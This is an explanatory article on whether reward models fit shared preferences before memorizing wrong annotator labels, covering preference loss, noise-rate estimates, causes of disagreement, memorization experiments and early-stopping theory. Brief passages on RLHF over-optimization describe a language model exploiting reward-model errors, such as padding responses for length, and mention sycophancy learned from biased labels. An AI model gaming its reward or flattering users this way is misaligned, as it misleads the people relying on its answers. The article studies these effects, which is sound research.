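# Do reward models learn systematic preferences before memorizing annotator errors?

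## What does the claim about learning order say?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number scoring how good the response is. Developers train it on human comparisons. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training adjusts the network until it tends to score the marked response higher. Developers then use the scores to train a language model, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

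Some annotator labels are wrong. Experiments on image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, suggest that networks learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorize individual wrong labels. If reward models learn in the same order, a developer might stop training before the model memorizes the errors, or use the delay to find them. Both uses depend on assumptions that are easy to confuse, so the terms need defining first.

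### From comparisons to scores

Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected such pairs for InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairs, one for every combination of two.

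Other projects show two responses side by side and ask how strongly the annotator prefers one. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without one. Developers commonly reduce the answer to a binary label before training, so a strong preference and a very slight one look the same in the data. "Chosen" also means only "better than the alternative shown", so both responses may be correct or both may be wrong.

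The reward model usually starts out as a language model whose last layer the developers replace with one that outputs a single number. The margin of a pair is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, the probability that an annotator prefers the chosen response is σ(margin), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) is the sigmoid function. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability:

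loss = −log σ(margin) = log(1 + e^(−margin))

Training lowers the average of this quantity over all pairs. Three values show how it behaves.

| Margin | Probability given to the label | Loss | Pull on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |

The last column is the size of the loss's slope, which determines how strongly the pair pushes its own margin up at the next training step. The push is weak if the model already orders the pair as labelled and strong if it doesn't. Reversing a label changes the sign of the margin, so a pair with a loss of 0.13 under one label has a loss of 2.13 under the other. The formula uses only differences between scores. As Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, adding a constant to every score for a given prompt therefore changes nothing, so a score has no absolute meaning.

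In RLHF the reward model takes the place of the human judge. The language model writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty, weighted by a coefficient β, limits how far the language model drifts from its starting point. At this stage the language model is trained only on the scores, not the original comparisons, so if the reward model adds half a point for length alone, the language model will learn to write longer responses. Lambert distinguishes overfitting, in which the reward model memorizes its training pairs and does worse on new ones, from over-optimization, in which the language model keeps getting better at earning a score that was an imperfect target from the start. The two can look similar from outside. Learning order concerns overfitting, although an overfitted reward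 model also gives the language model more errors to exploit.

### Wrong labels and memorized labels

Labels can be wrong in different ways, and here the kind of error matters more than the noise rate, which is the share of pairs whose label is wrong by a stated standard. The three pairs below are invented.

A random error is a wrong label that can't be predicted from features the pair shares with other pairs. For example, a prompt asks for the boiling point of water at sea level, one response gives 100 °C and the other 90 °C, and a tired annotator clicks the wrong button. Nothing in the prompt or the responses could be used to predict that the annotator would mislabel this pair.

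A systematic error follows a pattern across many pairs. Suppose a user asks how many days a leap year has. One response is "366", and the other is a friendly paragraph on the history of the calendar that concludes with 365. The annotator picks the paragraph, as this annotator and others often do when one answer looks more thorough. Lambert lists verbosity, formatting habits and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth) among the biases that enter preference data this way.

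An ambiguous pair is one on which careful annotators are split or undecided, so neither label is plainly wrong. An example is a pair of condolence notes, one restrained and one warm. The Bradley-Terry model represents the split as a probability. If 70 percent of careful annotators favour the warm note, the best margin for it is log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. Labels from the other 30 percent then have a loss of 1.20, even though the reward model is exactly right and nobody has made a mistake.

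A reward model has memorized a pair if it fits the pair's label but would have predicted otherwise without that pair in its training data. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) measures this by training the same reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of the data, with each pair present in 20 and absent from five. The memorization score is the average probability given to the pair's label when the pair was present, minus the average when it was absent. Suppose the boiling-point slip gets 0.85 with the pair in training and 0.15 without it. Its score is 0.70, and the model has memorized it. An ordinary pair might get 0.95 and 0.90, for a score of 0.05, because the model could learn to predict its label almost as well from the other pairs.

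A memorized label can be correct. Verhoeven and colleagues found that in many of the highest-scoring pairs, the chosen response was very short, sometimes a single word. Their models had learned the rule that longer responses win, so they had to learn the exceptions one at a time, whether or not the annotators were right.

Learning order is the order in which a model fits different kinds of examples or patterns during training. Developers measure training time in epochs, which are full passes over the training data. Early stopping means ending training before the training loss reaches its minimum, usually when performance peaks on held-out pairs, which are not used for training.

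### Three claims

The idea goes back to Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, who concluded in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) that networks "learn simple patterns first, before memorizing". In one experiment, they trained a small network for one epoch from 100 different random starting points. With real images, the network got many examples right every time and many others wrong every time. With random data, the examples differed much less in difficulty. They took this to mean that real data contain patterns that the network reliably learns in the first epoch, and that some examples fit those patterns better than others.

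The learning order seen in those image networks may not carry over to reward models. The image networks began from random weights, and some trained for up to 1,000 epochs. A reward model starts from a language model already trained on a large amount of text, and its own training often lasts one epoch, so "late" may mean the second half of a single pass through the data. People's hopes for the learning order also involve three claims, each of which can fail separately.

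The claim is that training fits shared preferences before it fits random errors. To test this directly, experimenters flip some training labels on purpose, so they know which ones are wrong. During training, they track the model's accuracy on held-out pairs with trustworthy labels and how often it agrees with the flipped labels. An imperfect model agrees with some flipped labels by accident, so a model with 70 percent accuracy should agree with about 30 percent of them even if it has memorized nothing. If the claim is right, agreement with the flipped labels should start near one half, fall as the model learns real preferences, and rise again only later. If agreement instead rises from the first steps while held-out accuracy is still climbing, that is evidence against the claim.

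The ordering claim applies only to random errors. A habit among annotators of choosing the longer answer is a preference that appears across many pairs, so the claim gives no reason to expect a model to learn it late.

**The stopping claim is that stopping training at the right moment therefore keeps the shared preferences and avoids the errors.** Training to the end certainly doesn't avoid them. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), which treats models trained on scores for single responses, splits the training loss into a part measured against true labels and a part measured against false ones, and shows that minimizing the whole loss requires minimizing the second part too. But this doesn't show that a good stopping point exists. Evidence for one would be a moment when the model has fitted few flipped labels and is about as accurate as the same model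 trained on clean data. Evidence against one would be a model that starts to memorize errors while it is still learning some rare but legitimate preference, such as that a legal answer should name the jurisdiction.

The developer also has to decide when to stop training, using held-out labels that contain errors of their own. Random errors do limited harm. If 20 percent of held-out labels are randomly flipped, a true accuracy of 75 percent is measured as 65 percent on average, but a more accurate model still tends to score higher, so measured accuracy peaks at roughly the same point in training. Systematic errors can move the peak, because a model that learns them scores higher on the held-out set. A benefit from early stopping would not by itself prove the claim about learning order, since a shorter run might help for another reason, such as keeping margins from growing too large.

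The **detection claim** is that a pair's loss during training therefore reveals whether its label is wrong. Small-loss selection assumes this, keeping examples with low loss because their labels are supposedly more likely to be right. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) argue a version of the claim for reward models, that noisy pairs show persistently high losses that fluctuate sharply. They sort pairs into a robust group with low average loss, a non-robust group with high loss and low accuracy, and an ambiguous group whose loss varies a lot and on which the model does little better than chance. When they inspected the ambiguous group by hand, they found a number of pairs whose responses people also struggle to tell apart.

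To test the detection claim, careful annotators would have to relabel pairs without knowing their losses. Wrong labels heavily concentrated among the high-loss pairs would support the claim. Many correct labels among the high-loss pairs, or many wrong labels among the low-loss pairs, would count against it.

There is good reason to expect both, because the loss depends only on the margin and therefore measures how far a label disagrees with the model's current scores. For example, a reward model that has learned to favour long answers might be trained on a pair in which the user asked for a yes or no and the annotator rightly chose "No." over three paragraphs. The margin might be −2 and the loss 2.13. The boiling-point slip might have exactly the same margin and loss. If the model fits both labels late, we cannot distinguish the error from the correct but unusual choice using the loss curves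 alone. The leap-year pair, whose label wrongly favours the longer answer, could have a low loss from early on.

Work on images ran into the same difficulty. *Late Stopping* (2023) notes that selecting examples by large loss does not separate mislabelled examples from correct hard ones. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022) mixed simple handwritten digits with more complex photographs and found that networks learned many of the photographs as slowly as mislabelled examples. The mislabelled examples could still be distinguished because the networks forgot them quickly once training moved on to other data. Training may well leave usable traces of a wrong label, but this is a weaker claim than that the loss reveals it.

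### Evidence from direct preference optimization

Part of the evidence comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO trains the language model itself on the same kind of preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The implicit reward for a response is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the language model now gives the response and the probability that a fixed reference model gives it. The DPO loss is the Bradley-Terry loss computed with these rewards. With β = 0.1, if training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 12 and lowered that of the rejected one by 8, the margin is 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the loss is again 0.13.

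DPO therefore faces the same wrong labels under the same loss, which makes its learning order relevant, but it may generalize differently. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) found that the implicit reward fits the training data about as well as a separate reward model does but generalizes less well to new data, especially when the new data differ in kind. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) attributes this gap to the implicit reward depending more heavily on the particular words in a response. Raising the implicit reward of one response can leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it. A separate reward model uses an internal representation of the whole text, which can be similar for two paraphrases. The two methods thus differ in which patterns count as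 shared by many pairs, so DPO may start to memorize errors at a different point than a reward model does.

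## How much human preference data is wrong, and in what ways?

Papers on noisy preferences often say that 20 to 40 percent of labels are wrong. Zhang, Jing and colleagues, for instance, write that 20 to 40 percent of the pairs in open datasets may be corrupted. But most of the figures behind that range measure how often two people, or a person and a model, choose different responses. The share of labels that are wrong at random is probably much smaller.

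### Agreement between annotators

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI hired labelers to compare pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Two labelers who judged the same pair picked the same summary 72 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent. On a set of comparisons between summaries from one small model, OpenAI's own researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time and with the labelers 77 percent. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) puts agreement among crowdworkers at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere at 60 to 70 percent, slightly below OpenAI's 72 percent average.

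Agreement also depends on how people count ties. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues collected votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on chatbot answers to the 80 MT-Bench questions. Two people agreed 81 percent of the time when both picked a winner, but only 63 percent when a tie counted as a third option. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports similar raw agreement for MT-Bench, 82.7 percent, but a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.478, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

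Turning agreement into an error rate requires an assumption. Suppose every pair has a correct answer and each annotator misses it independently with the same probability e. Two annotators then agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², because they can both be right or both be wrong. Agreement of 72 percent gives e ≈ 0.17. If the mistakes cluster on hard pairs, the same agreement allows for up to 28 percent wrong labels. If instead nobody makes mistakes but careful annotators split 83 to 17 on every pair, agreement is still 72 percent and no labels are wrong.

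Majority voting doesn't settle whether labelers disagree because they make mistakes or because their preferences differ. On some pairs OpenAI took the majority choice of three labelers, which raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent. A uniform error rate of 17 percent and a uniform 83 to 17 split in preferences both predict a rise to about 78 percent. High agreement can also hide errors, since annotators who all tend to choose the longer answer will agree on pairs that they all get wrong.

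Asking people to reconsider their choices is more informative. OpenAI's researchers agreed on 65 to 80 percent of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95 percent of those they had discussed with each other. Some had presumably missed something the first time, though others may have deferred to a colleague. Zheng and colleagues showed annotators GPT-4's judgment when it differed from their own. The annotators called it reasonable in 75 percent of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34 percent. GPT-4 and the annotators differed on 15 percent of votes when ties were excluded, so if the 34 percent applies to those votes, people would revise about 5 percent of their labels. This estimate is rough because it leaves out errors that GPT-4 also made and includes sound choices that people changed after seeing its judgment.

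### Where the noise rates by dataset come from

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) compiled the noise rates that later papers cite. They define a noisy preference as one that disagrees with the ground truth, such as an expert's judgment. They didn't estimate the rates themselves. Each rate whose origin is clear is 100% minus an agreement rate from someone else's paper.

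Gao and colleagues cite Zheng and colleagues and five other papers for figures on how often a model's choices match human labels. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) tests an AI labeler on TL;DR, the Reddit summaries from OpenAI's project. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) trains a model to rank the same summaries. Gao and colleagues cite both *SLiC-HF* and *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) for TL;DR. *UltraFeedback* (2023) introduces a reward model called UltraRM and tests it on several public datasets, including Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), which comes from Reddit votes, and WebGPT, whose answers were written with the help of web search. *Llama 2* (2023) gives results for Meta's own preference data.

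| Dataset | Comparison | Agreement (%) | Listed noise rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | One person with another | 81 without ties, 63 with | 19–37 |
| MT-Bench | GPT-4 with people | 85 without ties, 66 with | 15–34 |
| Chatbot Arena | GPT-4 with users | 64 with ties (upper end of range) | 22–36 |
| TL;DR | AI labeler with people | 78.0 | 22 |
| TL;DR | Trained ranking model with people | 73.2 (upper end of range) | 21.3–27 |
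| Meta helpfulness and safety | GPT-4 with people | 58.6 and 58.1 | 41.4–41.9 |
| Meta helpfulness and safety | Meta's reward models with people | 63.2 and 64.5 | 35.5–36.8 |
| SHP | UltraRM with Reddit votes | 73.7 | 26.3 |
| WebGPT | UltraRM with people | 65.2 | 34.8 |

The range of 35.5 to 41.9 percent that is sometimes quoted for SHP belongs to Meta's data.

Only the first row compares people's labels with other people's. Gao and colleagues attribute it to crowd workers, although most of the annotators were graduate students, and the upper end of its range counts it as noise when one person marks a tie and another marks a slight preference. In the other rows, the human label is treated as correct, and the noise rate measures how often the machine disagrees with it. That suited Gao and colleagues' purpose because developers often use models to label preference pairs, but it is a mistake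 to cite these rates as the share of human labels that are wrong.

Comparing a reward model's choices with human labels doesn't isolate label errors, because the model makes mistakes too. UltraRM matched 65.2 percent of the WebGPT labels without having trained on that dataset. If the labels were perfect, the model would be wrong on 34.8 percent of pairs. Assuming the model's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators', about 20 percent of the labels would be wrong if the model were right on 75 percent of pairs, and about 28 percent if it were right on 85 percent.

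Meta's annotators also recorded how much better the chosen response was, and its safety reward model disagreed with their labels more often on close calls. The model matched 94.3 percent of the labels on safety pairs marked "significantly better", 76.3 percent on "better", 65.7 percent on "slightly better" and 55.3 percent on "negligibly better" or unsure. The average was 64.5 percent. The 35.5 percent noise rate counts every mismatch as an error, although the annotators themselves saw little difference on many of those pairs. Among the clearest safety pairs, at most about 6 percent of labels can be wrong unless the model has learned the same errors. Helpfulness appears harder to judge, since Meta's helpfulness model matched only 80.7 percent of the labels even on the clearest pairs.

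Whether the true error rate is nearer 10 percent or 40 percent matters a good deal. Gao and colleagues added known amounts of noise to DPO training and measured how often the trained model's responses beat those of the model it started from. Below 30 percent noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40 percent, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points.

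### The Cleanlab audit

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* provides more recent estimates. It audits five datasets with Cleanlab, a tool that flags a label when a model predicts a different label with high confidence.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
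| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

The paper reports no human check of the flagged labels, and the two large figures are hard to trust. The audit was part of a method that scores single responses, not pairs. HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, has about 161,000 training pairs, half the number of samples in the audit. The audit therefore appears to have treated each chosen response as a good example and each rejected one as a bad example. But an annotator may reject a good response because the other one is better. If a model rates the rejected response highly, Cleanlab may flag its label even though the annotator made no mistake.

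The three datasets with low rates include ratings of individual responses, so they avoid this problem, which may explain much of the gap. If the model could barely predict the labels from single responses, the rate would also probably be near 50 percent, as it is for SHP.

The estimates of 1 to 6 percent may be too low, because Cleanlab looks for labels that depart from what a model has learned and so tends to miss errors that follow a pattern. GPT-4 supplied the UltraFeedback ratings, for example. If it consistently overrated a certain style, a model trained on those ratings would learn to do the same, and Cleanlab would flag few of the errors. The rates are better read as estimates of irregular errors than of all errors.

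Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and averaged the models' margins for each training pair. The average was negative for about 25 percent of pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels. They then had GPT-4 relabel the validation set, sorted the pairs by average margin and divided them into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with 16 percent of the human labels in the group with the lowest margins, 54 percent in the group nearest zero and 96 percent in the group with the highest.

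In one pair with a strongly negative margin, the annotator preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice on studying for a test. HH-RLHF probably contains many labels that most people would reject. But 25 percent is not a noise rate, because it includes close calls and GPT-4 may share some of the reward models' preferences.

### Why annotators disagree

The most direct evidence on causes comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, who obtained the individual judgments behind two datasets. MultiPref has four annotators for each of about 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of about 12,000. The researchers looked for pairs on which annotators preferred different responses, leaving out those where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. This left 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. They then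 read samples of these pairs and assigned causes, often more than one per pair. The main ones were:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
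| Faults in a response, such as false statements | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, not annotator errors. Unclear prompts account for about a fifth of them. Differing values, as far as they show up in disputes over safety and refusals, matter in MultiPref but hardly at all in HelpSteer2, which suggests that the shares depend heavily on the prompts. Three of the researchers independently assigned causes to only 50 pairs from each dataset, and they agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa was just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

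These shares include few close calls because of how the researchers selected the pairs. In 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators on each side considered their choice significantly better, so few of those pairs can be close calls.

The table also has no category for slips, such as an annotator clicking the wrong button or stopping reading halfway. Its last row covers mistakes in the responses themselves. We can't find the share of slips by subtracting the other categories from the total, because a slip leaves no trace in the text. A reviewer explaining why people disagreed about a long answer and a short one will probably settle on length, even if the real cause was a slip.

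The last row is a clue to another kind of mistake, because annotators who prefer a response containing a false statement have often failed to notice it. This row covers about 5 percent of all pairs in MultiPref (14 percent of 39 percent) and 6 percent in HelpSteer2 (24 percent of 24 percent). Some of those annotators will have seen the false statement and thought it minor, but others will have missed it for recurring reasons, such as the response's confident tone, which would make the error systematic.

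### How much could be random error?

None of these studies measures random slips directly, but OpenAI's agreement figure gives an upper limit. Slips are equally likely on easy and hard pairs, so if they were the only source of disagreement, the slip rate would be the 17 percent calculated above. Any disagreement over taste or unclear prompts would make it lower. The other evidence is the 5 percent of votes that people might revise after seeing GPT-4's verdict, the limit of about 6 percent on Meta's clearest safety pairs, and Cleanlab's 1 to 6 percent on datasets with individual ratings. These figures measure different things, and each includes some errors that aren't random. For trained and reasonably careful annotators, a random error rate in the low single digits seems plausible and 10 percent would be high, though hurried crowd workers could make more errors.

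Zhang, Jing and colleagues suggest estimating a dataset's noise rate by having experts or a stronger model relabel a random 5 percent of it. However, this method counts differences in taste between the original annotators and the relabellers as noise. A better estimate would require asking the same annotators to judge the same pairs again some weeks later.

Differences in taste also complicate the learning-order claim. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, separates systematic variation from random variation and treats only the systematic kind as learnable. One annotator's consistent preference for short answers is systematic, but a standard reward model doesn't receive the annotator's identity. It can learn that 70 percent of people prefer the warmer condolence note, but it can't predict which labels will come from the other 30 percent, so it can fit those labels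 closely only by memorizing them.

Such minority labels therefore behave much like random errors in training. Together, minority labels and random errors make up between 17 and 28 percent of labels at OpenAI's level of agreement, several times the likely share of random errors alone. If a reward model fits all of these labels late, most of the labels it fits last will be legitimate minority opinions.

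## Why would a network fit shared patterns before individual wrong labels?

A reward model can fit random errors only by memorizing them, but that doesn't explain why it would fit them late. The usual explanation comes from research on classifiers and depends on how training adds up the effects of many examples.

### The experiments on image classifiers

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) reports training standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, after replacing every training label with a random one. A small version of the Inception network still reached 100 percent accuracy on the training set, but it scored 9.78 percent on test images, about what guessing would give. With the true labels and the same settings, it again reached 100 percent in training and scored 85.75 percent on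 test images. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.20 percent of the random labels.

Zhang and colleagues found that networks can fit random labels. Many researchers had assumed that networks do well on new data because they can only fit fairly simple patterns, but as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains, a network limited in that way would have had high training error on random labels. So if networks fit wrong labels late, the reason must lie in the course of training rather than in an inability to fit them. Zhang and colleagues saw a hint of this in their learning curves. With random labels, the loss took longer to start falling, although it then fell quickly, and the more labels they randomized, the longer the network took to fit them all.

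Arpit and colleagues used the same method to study the order of learning. They trained a network with two layers of 4,096 units on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. In the central experiment, they gave random labels to between 20 and 80 percent of the training examples and tracked training and validation accuracy. Validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy was high, then fell as the network fit the random labels.

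They also measured the complexity of the learned function by counting the validation images whose predicted category changed after a tiny alteration (at most 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255). The share of such images rose sharply as the network went from fitting real patterns to fitting noise. This makes sense because a smooth boundary can separate most cats from most ships, but it has to bend around a single image to label one cat a ship. In another experiment, enlarging the training set lengthened training much more when the images were random noise than when they were real. A new photograph of a ship mostly repeats what the network has already learned from other ships, whereas each random image has to be memorized.

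The central experiment measured accuracy on the whole training set, which doesn't show which labels the network has fitted. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) tracked clean and flipped labels separately while training a ResNet-34, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 with 40 percent of the labels flipped. At first the network predicted the true category for many of the mislabelled images, but later it predicted their wrong labels. The result doesn't seem to depend on one setup, since Yao, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Searching to Exploit Memorization Effect in Learning with Noisy Labels*, found that test accuracy rose and then fell across three datasets, several network designs and three training algorithms.

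### A worked example with 100 pairs

We can see the same behaviour in a very small reward model trained on 100 preference pairs, each with one response that answers the question and one that doesn't. The label favours the response that answers in 80 pairs and is flipped in the other 20.

The model has one shared weight, w, and a private weight for each pair. In a clean pair, the margin is w plus the private weight. In a flipped pair, it is the private weight minus w, because the chosen response fails to answer. All weights start at zero, so every margin is zero and every loss is 0.69.

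At a margin of zero, each pair pulls its own margin up with a strength of 0.5. The 80 clean pairs pull w up and the 20 flipped pairs pull it down, so the net pull on w is 80 × 0.5 − 20 × 0.5 = 30. Each private weight gets a pull of 0.5 from its own pair. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to the net pull on it, so after one step of size 0.01, w is 0.3 and each private weight is 0.005. The loss is now about 0.55 on clean pairs and 0.85 on flipped ones.

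As w grows, the clean pairs pull less and the flipped pairs pull more. If the private weights stayed near zero, w would settle where the two sides balance:

80 × σ(−w) = 20 × σ(w), so w = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

At that point the model gives the response that answers a probability of 0.8, which matches the labels. Each clean pair still pulls on its private weight with a strength of 0.2, and each flipped pair with a strength of 0.8. The private weights of flipped pairs therefore grow about four times as fast, until they outweigh w. Continuing the calculation gives these approximate values:

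| Step | Shared weight w | Private weight, clean pair | Private weight, flipped pair | Loss, clean pair | Loss, flipped pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.21 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 1.10 |
| 240 | 1.54 | 0.40 | 1.54 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 2.15 | 0.95 | 3.73 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

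The model agrees with every clean label after the first step and with no flipped label until about step 240. It fits the flipped labels last because clean labels outnumber them on the only feature they share with other pairs, not because anything in the calculation identifies them as wrong. If all 20 flipped labels also favoured the longer response and the model had a weight for length, those pairs would all push that weight in the same direction, and the model would begin to learn the error at once.

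Memorization does little harm in this example. A new pair has no private weight, so its margin is w, and the model still orders it correctly at step 1,000. But it becomes overconfident, giving the better response a probability of 0.90 when only 80 percent of labels favor it. In real networks, test accuracy falls, presumably because no weight is fully private, so the changes that fit one wrong label also alter predictions for other inputs.

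The order isn't guaranteed either. With n pairs and a noise rate of ε, the initial pull on w is n(1 − 2ε) times the pull on a private weight, or 60 times in the example. But if each pair's private feature is ten times as strong as the shared one, the pull on a private weight is ten times larger, and each change in that weight moves the margin ten times as far. The first step then adds 0.5 to every margin through the private weights and changes it by only 0.3 through w, so the model fits the flipped labels immediately. If the private features are s times as strong as the shared one, the order holds at the first step only if n(1 − 2ε) is larger than s². It can therefore fail when noise is close to 50 percent, when only a few pairs share the pattern, or when the pairs are very distinctive.

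### A proof of the two phases

Liu and colleagues proved that both phases occur in a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers. Their examples form two clusters in p-dimensional space, centred at the points v and −v, with random variation of standard deviation σ in every dimension. For a share Δ of the examples, a coin flip decides the label, so about Δ/2 of all labels are wrong. With two classes, the training loss has the same formula as the Bradley-Terry loss.

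The theorem's main conditions are that σ is below a limit that depends on Δ, and that p is between (1 − Δ/2)n and n, where n is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples and 20 percent wrong labels, p would have to be between 8,000 and 10,000. The result holds with a probability that approaches 1 as n and p grow.

Early in training, all examples contribute about equally to the gradient. Most labels are correct, so the average update points largely along v. Accuracy on the mislabelled examples, measured against their true labels, rises from about 50 percent to more than 99.99 percent. Meanwhile, the clean examples contribute less to the gradient and the mislabelled ones contribute more. Once the classifier has learned v, training moves it mostly in other directions, and with p close to n there are enough of these to fit every label. If training continues indefinitely, the classifier memorizes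 all the wrong labels.

The direction v corresponds to w in the 100-pair example, and the other directions correspond to the private weights. This is also why σ has to be small. The random part of an example has a squared length of about σ²p, which corresponds to s². If this squared length were too large, the classifier could fit each example separately from the start.

The theorem guarantees good accuracy at one moment early in training and complete memorization in the limit, but it doesn't give the time at which memorization begins. The researchers saw the same two phases in a simulation outside the proof's conditions, with 50 examples in 100 dimensions, where p is twice n.

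### A guarantee for early stopping

*Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) proves that there is a good point to stop training for networks with one hidden layer. The proof assumes that the training data form K tight clusters of roughly equal size and that all examples in a cluster have the same true label. Training starts from random weights and minimizes the squared difference between the network's output and the label.

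At most a fraction δ/8 of the labels in each cluster can be wrong, where δ is the smallest gap between the values that represent different classes. With two classes labelled −1 and 1, δ is 2, so up to a quarter of the labels in each cluster can be wrong. If the clusters are tight enough and the hidden layer is wide enough, the network at some point in training predicts the true label of every training example, including the mislabelled ones. Reaching that point takes a number of steps at most roughly proportional to K.

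The guarantee holds even if the wrong labels aren't random, as long as they are a small minority in every cluster. If annotators usually choose a longer but wrong answer in one cluster, most labels there are wrong and the guarantee no longer applies. By the same reasoning, the network would learn the annotators' habit before it fit the correct labels in that cluster.

The theorem also assumes that clusters are equal in size, which leaves out rare but legitimate preferences. It therefore can't show that a network learns these preferences before it starts to memorize errors.

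The proof depends on how the network's predictions change when its weights change. Changing some combinations of weights affects a whole cluster at once and changes the loss a lot. Separating one example from its neighbours requires changing combinations with much smaller effects, and gradient descent changes those slowly. Li and colleagues looked for this structure in a network with about 270,000 weights, using 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars. Only 10 to 20 combinations had more than a tenth of the effect of the strongest one.

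A second theorem gives a minimum distance that a network's weights must move for it to give two nearby examples different labels. This minimum is proportional to the gap between the labels divided by the distance between the examples, so it doubles when the examples are twice as close. Low learning rates and short runs both limit how far the weights can move, so they should delay memorization. However, the theorem gives only a lower limit and assumes that the network starts from random weights.

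Li and colleagues randomized half the labels in MNIST and trained a network on the data. When they stopped training early, the network's predictions still matched the true labels on nearly all the training images. By 200 epochs, it had fitted the wrong labels almost perfectly and did worse on test images.

### Theory for preference data

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) extends this kind of analysis to DPO and two related methods that also train a language model directly on preference pairs. It gives an upper bound on the share of new pairs for which the implicit reward favours the wrong response.

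They consider two kinds of noise. In mislabelled data, every label has the same probability ε of being flipped, as with random errors. In uncertain data, the probability that the label favours the better response is σ(r/ω), where r is the true difference in reward and ω sets the amount of uncertainty. Labels favouring the worse response are then most common when the two rewards are close, much as they are on ambiguous pairs.

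To make the mathematics manageable, the analysis assumes that each response is a single token, the unit of text that a language model reads and writes. Only two responses are possible, such as "yes" and "no". "Yes" is the better response to half of the prompts, and "no" is better for the other half. Within each half, the language model's internal representations of the prompts point in similar directions. The proof tracks only the last layer's weights.

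If the groups are tight and well separated, there are enough pairs, and training is short, the bound on the error rate is close to zero. The bound is the same for every noise rate up to a limit that approaches 50 percent as the number of pairs grows. This is because, as in the 100-pair example, every pair pulls equally hard at the start, so each flipped pair cancels one clean pair and a share 1 − 2ε of the pull remains. The number of pairs needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², so 40 percent noise takes about nine times as many pairs as 20 percent. Nearly the same bound holds for uncertain data, with an equivalent noise rate in place of ε. In this model at least, early training averages out minority opinions in much the same way as random errors.

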